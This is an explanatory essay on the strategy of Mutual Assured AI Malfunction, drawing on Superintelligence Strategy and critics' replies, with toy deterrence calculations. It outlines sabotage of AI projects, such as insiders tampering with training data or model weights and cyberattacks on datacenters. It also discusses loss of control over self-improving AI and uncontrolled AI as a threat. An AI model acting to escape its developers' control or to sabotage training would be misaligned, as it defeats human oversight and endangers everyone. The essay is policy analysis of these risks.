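# Which AI risks mutual sabotage deterrence can address

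## Sabotage deterrence and the three kinds of AI risk

Mutual sabotage deterrence is the idea that rival states can restrain each other's most dangerous AI projects by threatening to disable them. The best-known version is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025). Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI has to expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The paper calls such sabotage a maiming attack, which can range from covert tampering with a training run to a missile strike on a datacenter.

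The proposal contains both a forecast and advice. The forecast is that no great power would do nothing while a rival turned a lead in AI into an unassailable position. The advice is to discuss limits in advance, begin with mild interference and work toward inspections, so that the incentive to sabotage leads to a stable standoff. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to the paper's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) insist on separating the two, since the incentive would exist whether or not anyone took the advice. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also finds the forecast plausible, describing a "Threat of Sabotage" regime much like MAIM that may arise by default.

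In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still listed the United States' lack of a national AI deterrence strategy as a significant gap. The strategy it recommends would use sanctions and diplomatic penalties to deter theft and sabotage of American AI systems. This would protect AI projects from the kind of attack MAIM depends on.

### Superintelligence and intelligence recursion

Superintelligence means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. MAIM responds to the fear that a state with sole access to it could dominate all others. Hendrycks and Khoja mention possible "superweapons" such as advanced missile defenses, new drones and crippling cyberweapons, but they put more weight on speed, because a state with superhuman AI scientists would field each new breakthrough before its rivals could. It might even find a way around nuclear deterrence. A strategic monopoly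 is a lead that puts rivals, including nuclear powers, at one state's mercy. Promises would do little to ease rivals' fears; in Hendrycks and Khoja's example, Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance that the system was only for peaceful use.

The United States and China are probably only months apart in AI, as two critics of MAIM, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, have pointed out, which raises the question of whether anyone could get that far ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence recursion could create such a lead. Intelligence recursion is fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors. AI that only helps human researchers does not count.

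Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate the idea with a single AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace. By simple multiplication, 10,000 copies would supply the labor of a million human researchers. Progress would speed up by less than a millionfold, because experiments need chips and time, and copies of one researcher will tend to have the same ideas. But the argument does not depend on a speedup nearly that large. If research became only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year, and a six-month head start would be worth about five years at the old pace.

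Estimates of how long rivals would have to act vary widely. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the step from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that it could take days to weeks, in which case a rival might learn of the recursion too late to stop it. It is also hard to tell when the recursion starts. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares the problem to "salami slicing" in territorial disputes, because AI's help to AI researchers grows smoothly and a state can edge toward full automation without taking any step that plainly justifies an attack.

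A recursion, in which AI systems design their successors, poses two dangers. The state that runs it may gain a strategic monopoly, or it may lose control of the AI systems it has made, since human oversight would be thin. Hendrycks and Khoja add that even the state's allies would have good reason to worry, because a loss of control would threaten them too.

### Denial and punishment

To deter someone is to dissuade them from an action by threatening to make it not worthwhile. MIRI breaks deterrence into several conditions. The deterrer must draw a red line, an activity that would provoke a response, and be able to tell when someone crosses it. The other side must believe that the deterrer has both the means and the will to respond. The harm from the response must outweigh what the other side would gain by crossing the line. The other side must also weigh harms against gains, though it need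 not do so perfectly. MIRI gives the example of Taiwan. The United States stays vague about what it would do, but China can infer that an invasion would risk American military intervention and severe economic damage.

Threats of this kind can deter by denial, which persuades the other side that its project will fail, or by punishment, which persuades it that even a successful project will bring it more harm than benefit. A paper from the Atlantic Council (2021) quotes the political scientist John Mearsheimer on how these work in war. Punishment often means threatening an opponent's population and industry, while denial means convincing him that he "will not attain his goals on the battlefield."

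Schaub (2009) covers both denial and punishment with one comparison. The adversary weighs the expected value of defiance against that of compliance, and deterrence works when defiance has the lower expected value. For a forbidden AI project, let *p* be the chance of success, *B* the value of success, *C* what the state loses by trying and *S* the value of staying out. The state holds back when *pB* − *C* is less than *S*. Denial lowers *p*, and punishment raises *C*.

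Sabotage is less likely to deter a state when the prize is very large. Suppose, for illustration, that *C* is 10 and *S* is 20. If success is worth 100 and the project has a 60 percent chance, going ahead is worth 50, so the state goes ahead. If sabotage cuts the chance to 25 percent, going ahead is worth only 15, and the state stays out. But if success is worth 1,000, because it would bring mastery over every rival, sabotage has to cut the chance below 3 percent to deter the same state. MIRI makes this objection, arguing that a threat that only delays the project will not deter leaders who believe everything is at stake. *S* can change too, because staying out is tolerable only while the rival also stays out, so the threat has to be mutual.

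MAIM is essentially a threat of denial. Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and his colleagues object that a state therefore loses little by trying, since halting its own program would leave it about as badly off as having a rival maim it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, at the expense of research, and that ignoring demands to negotiate would give its rivals grounds for harsher measures. This reply is fair as far as it goes, but it relies on losses beyond the failure of the project and so moves some way toward punishment. The two strategies overlap in any case, as *Deterrence through Inflicting Costs*, a journal article on denial, acknowledges. A strike on a datacenter, for example, stops the project and also deprives its owner of hardware worth billions of dollars.

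### The ladder of maiming attacks

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the options as an escalation ladder, from the least visible to the most violent. The first step is espionage, which lets a state learn how advanced its rival's project is and where it is weak, without disabling anything. The next is covert sabotage. A well-placed or blackmailed insider might tamper with the training data or the model weights, the numbers that store what an AI system has learned. Hackers might quietly degrade a training run so that the finished model performs worse than expected.

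If covert sabotage is not enough, a state can turn to overt cyberattacks, for instance on a datacenter's cooling or on nearby power plants. The next step is physical strikes on datacenters, which the authors consider probably unnecessary. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a critique of the race to build human-level AI, says they are careful to present such strikes as a last resort. The most severe step is broader hostilities, in which a state threatens assets unrelated to AI. MIRI considers this step the shift from denial to punishment, since an attack on a port or an army does not make an AI project fail.

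MIRI sees two practical uses for an escalation ladder. It gives the target several chances to back down, and it lets the attacker, who cannot know in advance whether milder measures will work, try them before harsher ones. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists precedents for the lower rungs: Allied sabotage of Germany's nuclear program in the Second World War, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's.

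Hendrycks and Khoja disagree with MIRI about whether the same methods would stop an AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja think AI is currently an easy target because datacenters are too large and hot to put underground easily, most laboratories have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. MIRI is doubtful because developers monitor training runs closely and can go back to a saved copy if something spoils one. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked centrifuges in Iran, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. Both sides are arguing by analogy with nuclear cases, which fit imperfectly because a centrifuge hall is one site, while computing power for AI can be spread across many.

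*Against racing to AGI* warns that if better surveillance and security made covert sabotage and cyberattack infeasible, only the threat of ballistic attack would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. This is one of several objections that sabotage threats could themselves cause a conflict. Hendrycks and Khoja want rival projects to stay visible and vulnerable to each other. They advise states against fortifying a project so heavily that others would see it as a drastic escalation.

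### Preemption instead of retaliation

The name MAIM is a deliberate echo of MAD, mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack. What keeps that standoff in place is the second strike, the retaliation that a first strike cannot prevent. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic study of the AI race, puts the logic into a formula. Let π be the probability that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, *D* the damage from retaliation if it does not, and *I* the fixed cost of acting. Striking first pays only if the prize is worth more than

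*V* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

Suppose *D* is 100 and *I* is 1, which are again invented figures. With a 90 percent chance of disarming the enemy, an attack is attractive if the prize is worth a little over 12. With a 10 percent chance, the prize has to exceed 910. A state can therefore make an attack on it pointless by hiding its missiles well enough.

An AI race has no equivalent of the hidden missiles. In the model, whoever first builds human-level AI and keeps it under control dominates the loser in every domain, so the loser has nothing to retaliate with. If the winner fails to control it, both are ruined. A threat to retaliate afterwards is therefore not credible, and a rival that intends to act must do so while the project is under way.

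Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as preemption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. States disrupt a project because they see it as an imminent threat, even if they have not been attacked. MAIM depends on neither retaliation nor attribution, because a government that expects its training runs to fail has a reason not to start them, whoever the saboteur is. On this view, Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and Delaney are mistaken to object that retaliation would be unreliable and attacks hard to trace.

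The point about attribution holds for the threat of sabotage by itself. It holds less well for the escalation ladder, because Hendrycks and Khoja also want early attacks to warn a rival that it has gone too far, and a rival that mistakes sabotage for a software bug gets no warning. Their account is also more consistent than the original paper, which refers to "preventive sabotage" in its abstract but to a "retaliatory response" in its conclusion.

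Zilincik (2026), in *Legacies Worth Considering*, traces much of the confusion about "denial" to two military traditions, coercion and control. Coercion influences an opponent's choices, while control removes an option. Threatening to sabotage a project is coercion, and carrying out the sabotage is control. MAIM needs both because only the threat deters, but the threat is credible only if the sabotage would work. In tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept building AI, only more slowly. The sabotage achieved weak control and no deterrence, though the essay acknowledges that a handful of games is thin evidence.

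Nuclear deterrence also lets each side keep its weapons and tries to prevent their use. MAIM is supposed to prevent the dangerous system from being built, so each side needs to know what is happening in its rival's laboratories. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, stability depends on each side having sufficient visibility and sufficient ability to sabotage. MAIM is less demanding in one respect, because Hendrycks and Khoja ask it to hold only for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

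### Accident, misuse and structure

Which AI risks a threat of sabotage could reduce depends partly on how one classifies them. In 2019 most analysts divided them into misuse and accidents. Misuse risk is the possibility that people use AI unethically, most clearly when they intend harm, as with faked videos or drones that carry explosives. Accident risk is the possibility that AI systems cause harm by behaving in ways their makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) adopted this division in *Thinking About Risks From AI* but argued that it is incomplete.

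Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that the categories of misuse and accident cover only the last step before the harm, when a person misuses a system or the system fails. They gave the European railroads before the First World War as an example of a danger these categories miss. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, which, on one prominent but contested reading, helped cause a war that few wanted. Yet the trains ran as their builders intended, and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call a danger structural when technology changes the incentives and relations among actors in a way that leads to harm, without a single misuser or faulty system to blame.

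"Thinking About Risks From AI" offers a test for telling the three kinds of risk apart. A harm is misuse if different motives or less access for one malicious person would have prevented it, and an accident if a more careful or competent engineer would have. If changing any one person would have left the risk about the same, the cause is structural. The article compares this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

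AI can change the structure, and the structure can shape how AI is used. If AI helped one country to find another's hidden missiles and submarines, both might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, even if no AI took part in the fighting. Pressure from the structure can also contribute to accidents. In early 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off its emergency braking. They feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors, at a time when they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. A better vision system would not have prevented the accident, although early comment blamed the car's vision.

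The Uber case also shows that the categories overlap. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* acknowledges that defining structural risk as risk with especially important structural causes leaves its boundaries vague. A commenter on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* placed negligence between accident and misuse, since a negligent developer intends no harm but still deserves blame. The three terms are best used to ask what causes a danger, and a single disaster can have more than one kind of cause.

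### Rival states, rogue actors and uncontrolled AI

Hendrycks and colleagues sort the dangers by whom or what a government should worry about. Their three threats are rival states, rogue actors (terrorist groups and small pariah states) and uncontrolled AI. These don't match Zwetsloot and Dafoe's categories one to one, because Zwetsloot and Dafoe were asking how harm comes about.

One state's monopoly on power can be described as misuse or as a structural risk. If a government uses superintelligence to subjugate other countries, that is misuse, on a far larger scale than faked videos. But two governments with no wish to dominate anyone may each build superintelligence because the other might, and one of them will succeed first. The race would continue even if either government's leader were replaced by a milder one, so by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test the monopoly is a structural result. Hendrycks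 and Khoja use both descriptions, depending on the argument. They answer the charge that sabotage threats are coercive by saying that the real aggressor is the state that bids for dominance. When critics warn of premature attacks based on poor intelligence, Hendrycks and Khoja blame the pressures of any race to superintelligence.

As Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say, uncontrolled AI falls under all three of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's headings. Societies can lose control structurally, by handing more decisions to systems they depend on but do not understand. Someone may release a harmful AI on purpose. Developers may also lose control of a fast recursion by accident. That accident can itself have structural causes, if a government began the recursion with too few safeguards because it was afraid of coming second.

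The threat from rogue actors comes closest to matching a single kind of risk, misuse, since a terrorist who uses AI to make a virus is misusing it by any definition. Competition may also contribute, if he got the AI because laboratories neglected security to keep up with competitors. *Superintelligence Strategy* assigns this threat mainly to nonproliferation, which means keeping chips, model weights and dangerous capabilities away from rogue actors.

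The threat of sabotage may influence a government's decision to start or continue a project, but it cannot deter the AI itself. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that deterrence relies on an adversary who perceives threats and changes course to avoid punishment, and that an AI outside human control is unlikely to share those incentives. The threat therefore has to influence the people in charge before they lose control of the AI, and its effect depends partly on why they are building it. A government that starts a recursion out of ambition may give it up once sabotage makes success unlikely. A government that starts one out of fear will also need some way to see that its rival has stopped.

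## Which threats the authors assign to sabotage deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) present MAIM as one part of a three-part strategy, alongside nonproliferation and competitiveness. Competitiveness here means a state's efforts to keep its economic and military strength as AI spreads. They first reject three simpler approaches: leaving AI developers alone, agreeing to a moratorium, and racing for a monopoly on superintelligence. They write that rival states, rogue actors and the risk of losing control "call for more than a ..."

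In a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks describes the race for a monopoly as a new Manhattan Project, in which the United States would build superintelligence first and then tell other countries what to do. The plan depends on a large American lead, which he no longer thinks anyone can count on now that China is so close.

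### Six threats and three responses

Toward the end of the paper, a diagram matches six threats to the three parts of the strategy, two to each.

| Part of the strategy | Threat from states or groups | Way of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence (MAIM) | Destabilizing superweapons | Loss of recursion control |
| Nonproliferation | Terrorism | Unleashed AI agents |
| Competitiveness | Shifting economic power | Gradual erosion of control |

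A superweapon is destabilizing if it could upset the balance between great powers. Hendrycks's two examples in the interview are AI that makes the oceans transparent enough to reveal nuclear submarines and a missile defense good enough to blunt a nuclear counterattack. He expects the missile defense to come from a superintelligence, but he treats the ocean-scanning AI as a danger in itself. On that view, a state might have grounds for sabotage well before its rival was close to superintelligence.

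Loss of control appears in every row because Hendrycks and colleagues assign each of its three routes to a different part of the strategy. Deterrence covers only the accidental route, a recursion that escapes its developers' control. Deliberately releasing a harmful AI agent, a system that pursues goals on its own, counts as misuse and falls under nonproliferation, along with terrorism. Competitiveness is meant to address the gradual handover of decisions to AI.

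The authors propose competitiveness as a remedy for that last problem, even though competition is a large part of why companies and armies automate decisions. They use the term to include law and domestic policy. According to *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, a summary of the paper from the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, competitiveness includes clear rules that hold AI agents to the spirit of the law and policies that soften the economic shock of automation. Hendrycks expects liability law to help. If a company had to answer for what its agents did, it would watch them more closely and probably buy insurance, which would slow it down somewhat.

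As the entry on economic power shows, the authors do not suggest that a state should sabotage a rival's AI merely because it makes the rival richer. Hendrycks wants states to shift their competition to other fields, such as robotics, AI chips and drones. Drones are an awkward example, because they are also among the superweapons that Hendrycks and Khoja fear. He presumably means drones designed with ordinary AI, but a rival government might still struggle to tell a strong drone industry from the beginnings of a bid for dominance.

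### Whether the rival keeps control or loses it

According to the executive summary, superweapons and a runaway recursion both give states reason to sabotage another state's superintelligence project before it is finished. A state that hurries to build a superintelligence endangers every state, itself included, if it inadvertently loses control of the AI, and threatens the survival of its peers if it keeps control.

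This argument spares governments from having to agree on how hard superintelligence is to control. Let *q* be the chance that a rival's project ends in loss of control, *L* the harm this would do to another state, and *M* the harm to that state if the rival succeeds and stays in control. The expected harm from letting the project go ahead is

*qL* + (1 − *q*)*M*

When *L* and *M* are both large, *q* has little effect on whether sabotage is worthwhile. Suppose, using invented figures, that *L* is 100, *M* is 80 and a successful act of sabotage would bring the saboteur losses of 20. The expected harm from the rival's project is 82 if the chance of losing control is 10 percent, and 98 if it is 90 percent. Both are well above 20, so a government that trusts the rival's engineers to keep control and a government that expects them to fail would both find sabotage worthwhile, provided that it ended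 the project.

If a close ally of the state building the AI has little to fear from a superintelligence in friendly hands, *M* might be only 5. The ally's expected harm is then 14.5 at the low estimate of *q* and 90.5 at the high one, so it has reason to interfere only if it thinks control is likely to fail. Fear of a loss of control can therefore bring more states into the standoff, but it depends on a technical judgment about how likely that loss is, which fear of a monopoly does not require.

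In the interview by Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks supports that judgment by pointing to Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, whom he calls the three most cited AI researchers. He says all three think people might lose control of a recursion. Their view is a reason not to treat *q* as zero, but it doesn't indicate how large *q* is.

*M* can also change. Hendrycks expects states to block a recursion unless it takes place "under more agreeable conditions," with clear sharing of the benefits or some multilateral arrangement, and he thinks this would come much later. A credible promise to share would make a controlled superintelligence less frightening to other states. It would not reduce the danger of a recursion that nobody could control, so a multilateral project would still need good safeguards.

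Terrorists appear in neither half of the argument. A state could keep full control of its own AI and still fail to stop a terrorist group from stealing a copy. The theft might threaten the state that built the AI as much as its rivals, which would give both sides a reason to work together on security.

### Intent and capability

A threat depends on both intent and capability, and Hendrycks and colleagues use this distinction to explain why they treat rogue actors separately from superpowers. Deterrence constrains the intent of superpowers, which have a great deal to lose. Rogue actors are less predictable, so the authors would rather limit what these actors can do than rely on changing their intent.

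The Center for AI Safety lists three ways to keep terrorists from using AI to cause harm, none of which relies on deterring them. Governments would track high-end AI chips and stop smugglers from moving them. Developers would guard model weights as closely as classified intelligence. AI companies would build in safeguards that detect and block malicious use, much as firms that make DNA to order can refuse requests for dangerous pathogens. Hendrycks also cites older precedents, including international checks on fissile material and controlled lists of chemicals and pathogens.

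In the interview, host Kevin Frazier suggests that an AI with superhuman skill at cyberattacks or at making biological weapons would be enough to trigger MAIM. Hendrycks replies that it would depend on the capability. Biological weapons would be very dangerous in the hands of rogue actors but interest superpowers less. He calls chemical and biological weapons "poor man's atom bombs" and cites the treaty banning biological weapons as a sign that great powers can agree to keep them scarce. He therefore expects superpowers to cooperate on AI that could help make them. He does not think such AI would give one superpower a reason to sabotage another's project, although some cyber capabilities might.

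Whether MAIM applies to an AI depends on the threat it poses to another great power's position or nuclear deterrent, not on how many people it could kill. For example, an AI that helped terrorists start a pandemic could cause a catastrophe without giving Beijing or Washington any advantage over the other.

This division is weaker than it looks, partly because a maiming attack also takes away capability. In Zilincik's terms, threatening sabotage is coercion and carrying it out is control. The authors treat superpowers differently from terrorists because they hope the threat alone will usually be enough to deter superpowers, but have no such hope for terrorists.

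Whether threats can deter "rogue actors" also depends partly on how the term is defined. In the interview, Hendrycks uses it as shorthand for terrorists and for others who are imprudent, not very rational or lacking an instinct for self-preservation. Threats work poorly on such people almost by definition. But the paper also counts small pariah states as rogue actors, and their rulers may be very keen to survive. The Center for AI Safety's summary refers instead to "terrorist groups and non-state actors," which avoids this problem but leaves pariah states without a clear place in the scheme.

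Nonproliferation also supports deterrence. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, MAIM works only if destabilizing AI capabilities are "restricted to rational actors." If a reckless regime acquired a large stock of smuggled chips, understandings between the United States and China would not bind it, and both countries would have to worry about a project that threats might not stop. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore present keeping AI away from rogue actors as a condition for MAIM to work, not as a result of it.

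### Recursion in the wrong chapters

The diagram places the loss of control over a recursion under deterrence, but the paper discusses technical safeguards for a recursion in its chapter on nonproliferation. Nobody would need these safeguards if deterrence prevented every recursion. They would be useful if a state defied the threat of sabotage, or if the great powers later agreed to go ahead with one together on the terms Hendrycks mentions.

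These safeguards are still an odd fit for the chapter, since they are meant to help developers keep control of their own AI and have little to do with keeping it from terrorists. The chapter probably includes them because it also covers AI security in general. Training an AI to refuse to help a bioterrorist and keeping it under its developers' control both involve technical work on the AI itself, though the first guards against misuse and the second against an accident.

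An appendix lists metrics for a recursion under the heading of rogue actors, although a terrorist group is very unlikely to have the computing power for a recursion on the scale that the authors describe. The entry may just be an editorial slip. But a government that divided up its work by the appendix could send the warning signs of a recursion to its counterterrorism officials, when the people who would decide on sabotage need them most.

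The executive summary can cause a different confusion because it mentions loss of control without specifying the route. It describes a state accidentally losing control as it rushes for superiority, which fits a recursion but not the gradual or deliberate routes. Someone who read only the summary could easily conclude that MAIM addresses loss of control in general.

### Later statements from Hendrycks and his colleagues

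Later statements from the same circle mostly follow the diagram's division, and some make more modest claims for MAIM than the paper does. The Center for AI Safety repeats the argument about keeping or losing control, then adds that deterrence may constrain states but that the danger from terrorists calls for limits on proliferation. It credits the combination of deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness with reducing existential threats.

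The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper* gives a narrower account, describing MAIM as a response to any state's "aggressive pursuit of AI dominance." The statement mentions the difficulty of controlling increasingly autonomous AI only as one of the problems the paper describes, and does not suggest that sabotage would solve it.

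Hendrycks also keeps the three parts separate in his interview with Frazier and colleagues. Near the end, he lists what he thinks will make a difference: whether states deter each other from building superintelligence, whether countries have secure supply chains, and whether dangerous capabilities stay out of the hands of rogue actors. He gives AI companies a modest part in the last of these. He says they should test their models for malicious uses before release, which he thinks takes about a week, and add safeguards against the catastrophic ones. His answer does not rely on the threat of sabotage to protect the public from bioterrorists.

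*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a September 2025 essay by Hendrycks and Khoja, focuses on deterrence alone and leaves out terrorism and nonproliferation. It names recursion as an activity worth deterring, which covers both of the threats the diagram assigns to MAIM. The narrow focus is reasonable in a reply to critics of MAIM, but given the title, readers who first encounter the idea there might take deterrence for the whole strategy. The essay's closing claim is more limited: MAIM is the best option for maintaining stability.

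The essay also makes a more modest claim about loss of control. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that even if a state is determined to build superintelligence whatever its rivals threaten, tying sabotage to especially risky methods, such as a recursion, could push that state toward safer ones. Deterrence might then reduce the danger of an accident even if it failed to stop the project. The original two-part argument does not by itself imply this, because a state that built superintelligence safely would still threaten its peers, who would still have reason to sabotage it.

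### How other writers describe the claim

Outside summaries more often omit a threat than add one. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, introduces the argument through monopoly alone: great powers will fear for their survival if a rival develops superintelligence unilaterally, and so will forcibly prevent it. The Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war* likewise describes MAIM as a response to one nation's attempt at unilateral dominance. Maginative's *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, a trade-press article, covers both monopoly and loss of control, and lists nonproliferation and economic competitiveness as separate parts of the strategy.

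An opinion article in Common Dreams, *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), leaves out more and treats deterrence as the whole paper. It reports the paper's conclusion as a warning that any state openly seeking a monopoly on superintelligence will provoke sabotage, including attacks on datacenters. It says Schmidt reached the same conclusion as the physicist Max Tegmark, who called a race to human-level AI "a suicide race." Schmidt and his co-authors do reject a race for a monopoly on superintelligence, but they still want states to compete in AI. Competitiveness is one of the three parts of their strategy, and it includes bringing AI into the armed forces and making more AI chips at home.

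*Against racing to AGI* also discusses Hendrycks and colleagues' rejection of a race for monopoly, and contrasts MAIM with racing. In a race, each side tries to slow the other down while speeding itself up, whereas mutual deterrence slows both. The article traces the incentives for MAIM to a rival's possible decisive advantage and to "risks from advanced AI." The second phrase is broader than the diagram's "loss of recursion control," and a reader could take it to include dangers that Hendrycks and colleagues assign to nonproliferation or competitiveness. But the article describes a regime in which nobody builds superintelligence, and it does not claim that sabotage would keep existing AI from terrorists.

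None of these writers explicitly claims that sabotage alone would deal with monopoly, loss of control and misuse. Frazier came close with his remark about biological weapons, and Hendrycks immediately corrected him. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes the broadest version, a "Threat of Sabotage" regime in which countries use threats to keep AI capabilities low and to stop anyone from developing or deploying dangerous AI systems. If capabilities stayed low everywhere, terrorists would have weaker AI to misuse, so this regime could in principle reduce all three dangers.

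*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* calls MAIM one version of such a regime but does not attribute the wider aim to MAIM's authors. It also expresses considerable uncertainty about how likely the regime is, what it would look like and how stable it would be. Hendrycks's answer to Frazier suggests a further difficulty. To limit AI capabilities broadly, states would have to threaten each other over AI that is dangerous mainly in the hands of terrorists, such as a system with expert virology skills, and he doubts that superpowers have a reason to do that.

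## The case for it as a check on one state's monopoly of power

Of the dangers Hendrycks and colleagues discuss, one state's monopoly of power is the best suited to deterrence. This is because the threat of sabotage is directed at a government, which can understand a warning, has a great deal to lose and can change its plans.

### Superweapons and nuclear deterrence

Rivals usually learn to live with each other's military strengths, which Hendrycks and Khoja describe as "costly but bearable." They would find it harder to live with a steady stream of new weapons from superhuman AI scientists.

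Nuclear weapons are the biggest obstacle to a strategic monopoly. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, Hendrycks accepts that a monopoly would probably require getting around mutual assured destruction, and he calls this "a high bar."

Two superweapons together might remove most of a country's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country has 600 warheads. If better sensors let its enemy find and destroy 95 percent of them in a first strike, 30 are left. A missile defense that stops 90 percent of those lets three through. With the sensors alone, all 30 would get through, and with the missile defense alone, 60 would. A country facing both might give way in a crisis before anyone fired, because its threat to retaliate would be much weaker.

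Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could do this. Governments can keep nuclear command systems off outside networks, which protects them from most hackers. He also considers swarms of tiny drones that use small explosions to block missile launchers, but he expects enough launchers to escape that dozens of warheads might remain.

He distinguishes a decisive advantage, which would almost certainly let a state get its way, from an overwhelming one, which would let it get its way while losing almost nothing. If the United States could subdue China but might lose a few cities in the attempt, its advantage would be decisive but not overwhelming, and it might prefer to keep trading.

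China's leaders could hardly stake their survival on that preference. Delaney points out that the United States has sometimes pursued regime change against governments it saw as a challenge to its core interests. A promise of restraint would mean little once international pressure could no longer hold Washington to it. One possible remedy he suggests is a rule that American AI systems must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block anyone who tries to build a successor without the same rule. Washington may not want to accept such a strict limit, and Beijing would need proof that the systems actually had the rule.

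Michael Mazarr, a RAND researcher and prominent opponent of sabotage threats, proposes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the United States and China formally commit not to preempt each other's AI progress. But even he says the two countries trust each other too little for such commitments to be enough on their own.

### A Manhattan Project for superintelligence

An openly declared American bid for superintelligence is already being proposed. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has formally recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project.

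Hendrycks and colleagues imagine how a US bid for a monopoly of power might look. Washington uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it direct private industry, to channel AI chips to a compound in the desert. Top researchers work there, a large share of them necessarily Chinese nationals. Satellites can easily see the site, and Beijing can tell from its stated purpose what is coming.

The paper maps the possible outcomes of such a project as a tree. The first fork is whether China sabotages the project. If it does not, the next forks are which country pulls ahead, whether the leader keeps control of its recursion, and whether it creates a superweapon. A leader that keeps control and creates a superweapon crushes its rival. An uncontrolled recursion ends in omnicide, the death of everyone. The other paths end in escalation, including one on which the United States escapes sabotage,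 pulls ahead and keeps control but never gets a superweapon. On that path, the balance of power barely changes, but Beijing still treats the attempt as a severe provocation.

The tree has no probabilities, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that China holds back, an 80 percent chance that the United States then pulls ahead, a 70 percent chance that it keeps control, and a 50 percent chance that it gets a superweapon. The project's backers would then get the result they want 14 percent of the time.

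This shouldn't be taken too seriously, since a long enough chain of forks makes almost any outcome look unlikely. The tree also omits two things a government deciding whether to race has to consider: sabotage that fails or only delays the project, and what would happen if the United States never started.

### When racing pays

Suppose a government values a monopoly at 100, the status quo at 20 and a maimed project at minus 10, since it would have spent the money and lost the hardware. Let *s* be the chance that sabotage stops the project, and assume for simplicity that a project which escapes sabotage succeeds. Racing is then worth

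100(1 − *s*) − 10*s* = 100 − 110*s*

The status quo is better for the government when the expected payoff from racing falls below 20, which happens when the probability that sabotage succeeds, *s*, is greater than 80/110, or about 0.73. If sabotage is any less likely to succeed, the government races.

Now suppose a maimed project also brings a penalty of 40, perhaps through sanctions or attacks on assets unrelated to AI. A maimed project is then worth minus 50, and racing is worth 100 − 150*s*. The bar drops to 80/150, or about 0.53.

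So punishment can make up for unreliable sabotage but cannot replace it. The penalty of 40 applies only if sabotage works, because nobody could punish a state that had already won its monopoly. Even with a penalty of 1,000, sabotage would need about a 0.07 chance of working to deter a state, and if it had no chance of working, no penalty would deter.

The chance *s* is the chance that the rival attacks multiplied by the chance that the attack works. If an attack would work nine times in ten, the threat deters the government only if it thinks its rival is at least 81 percent likely to attack. With the further penalty, 59 percent is enough.

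A rival might decide not to attack. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might see a possible American monopoly as a smaller risk than nuclear war. In his later review, Delaney assumes that China expects an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, and estimates a roughly 60 percent chance that China would then set American AI back by at least six months. In the example, that chance is just high enough to deter if the penalty is included, but too low otherwise. The figure is also generous, since a project can survive a six-month delay.

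### The equal-cost objection

Rehman and his RAND colleagues Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr object that halting an AI program leaves a state about as badly off as having it sabotaged. If they are right, staying out has a payoff of minus 10 in the racing example, the same as a maimed project.

| Case | Value of staying out | Value of a maimed project | Chance of successful sabotage needed to deter |
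|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20 | −10 | above 0.73 |
| With a further penalty of 40 | 20 | −50 | above 0.53 |
| Halting costs as much as sabotage | −10 | −10 | none is enough |
| Halting costs as much as sabotage, with the penalty | −10 | −50 | above 0.73 |

If the objection is right, denial alone never deters a state from racing, because racing offers some chance of a monopoly and failure is no worse than giving up. Punishment restores the deterrent by making a badly damaged project clearly worse than an abandoned one.

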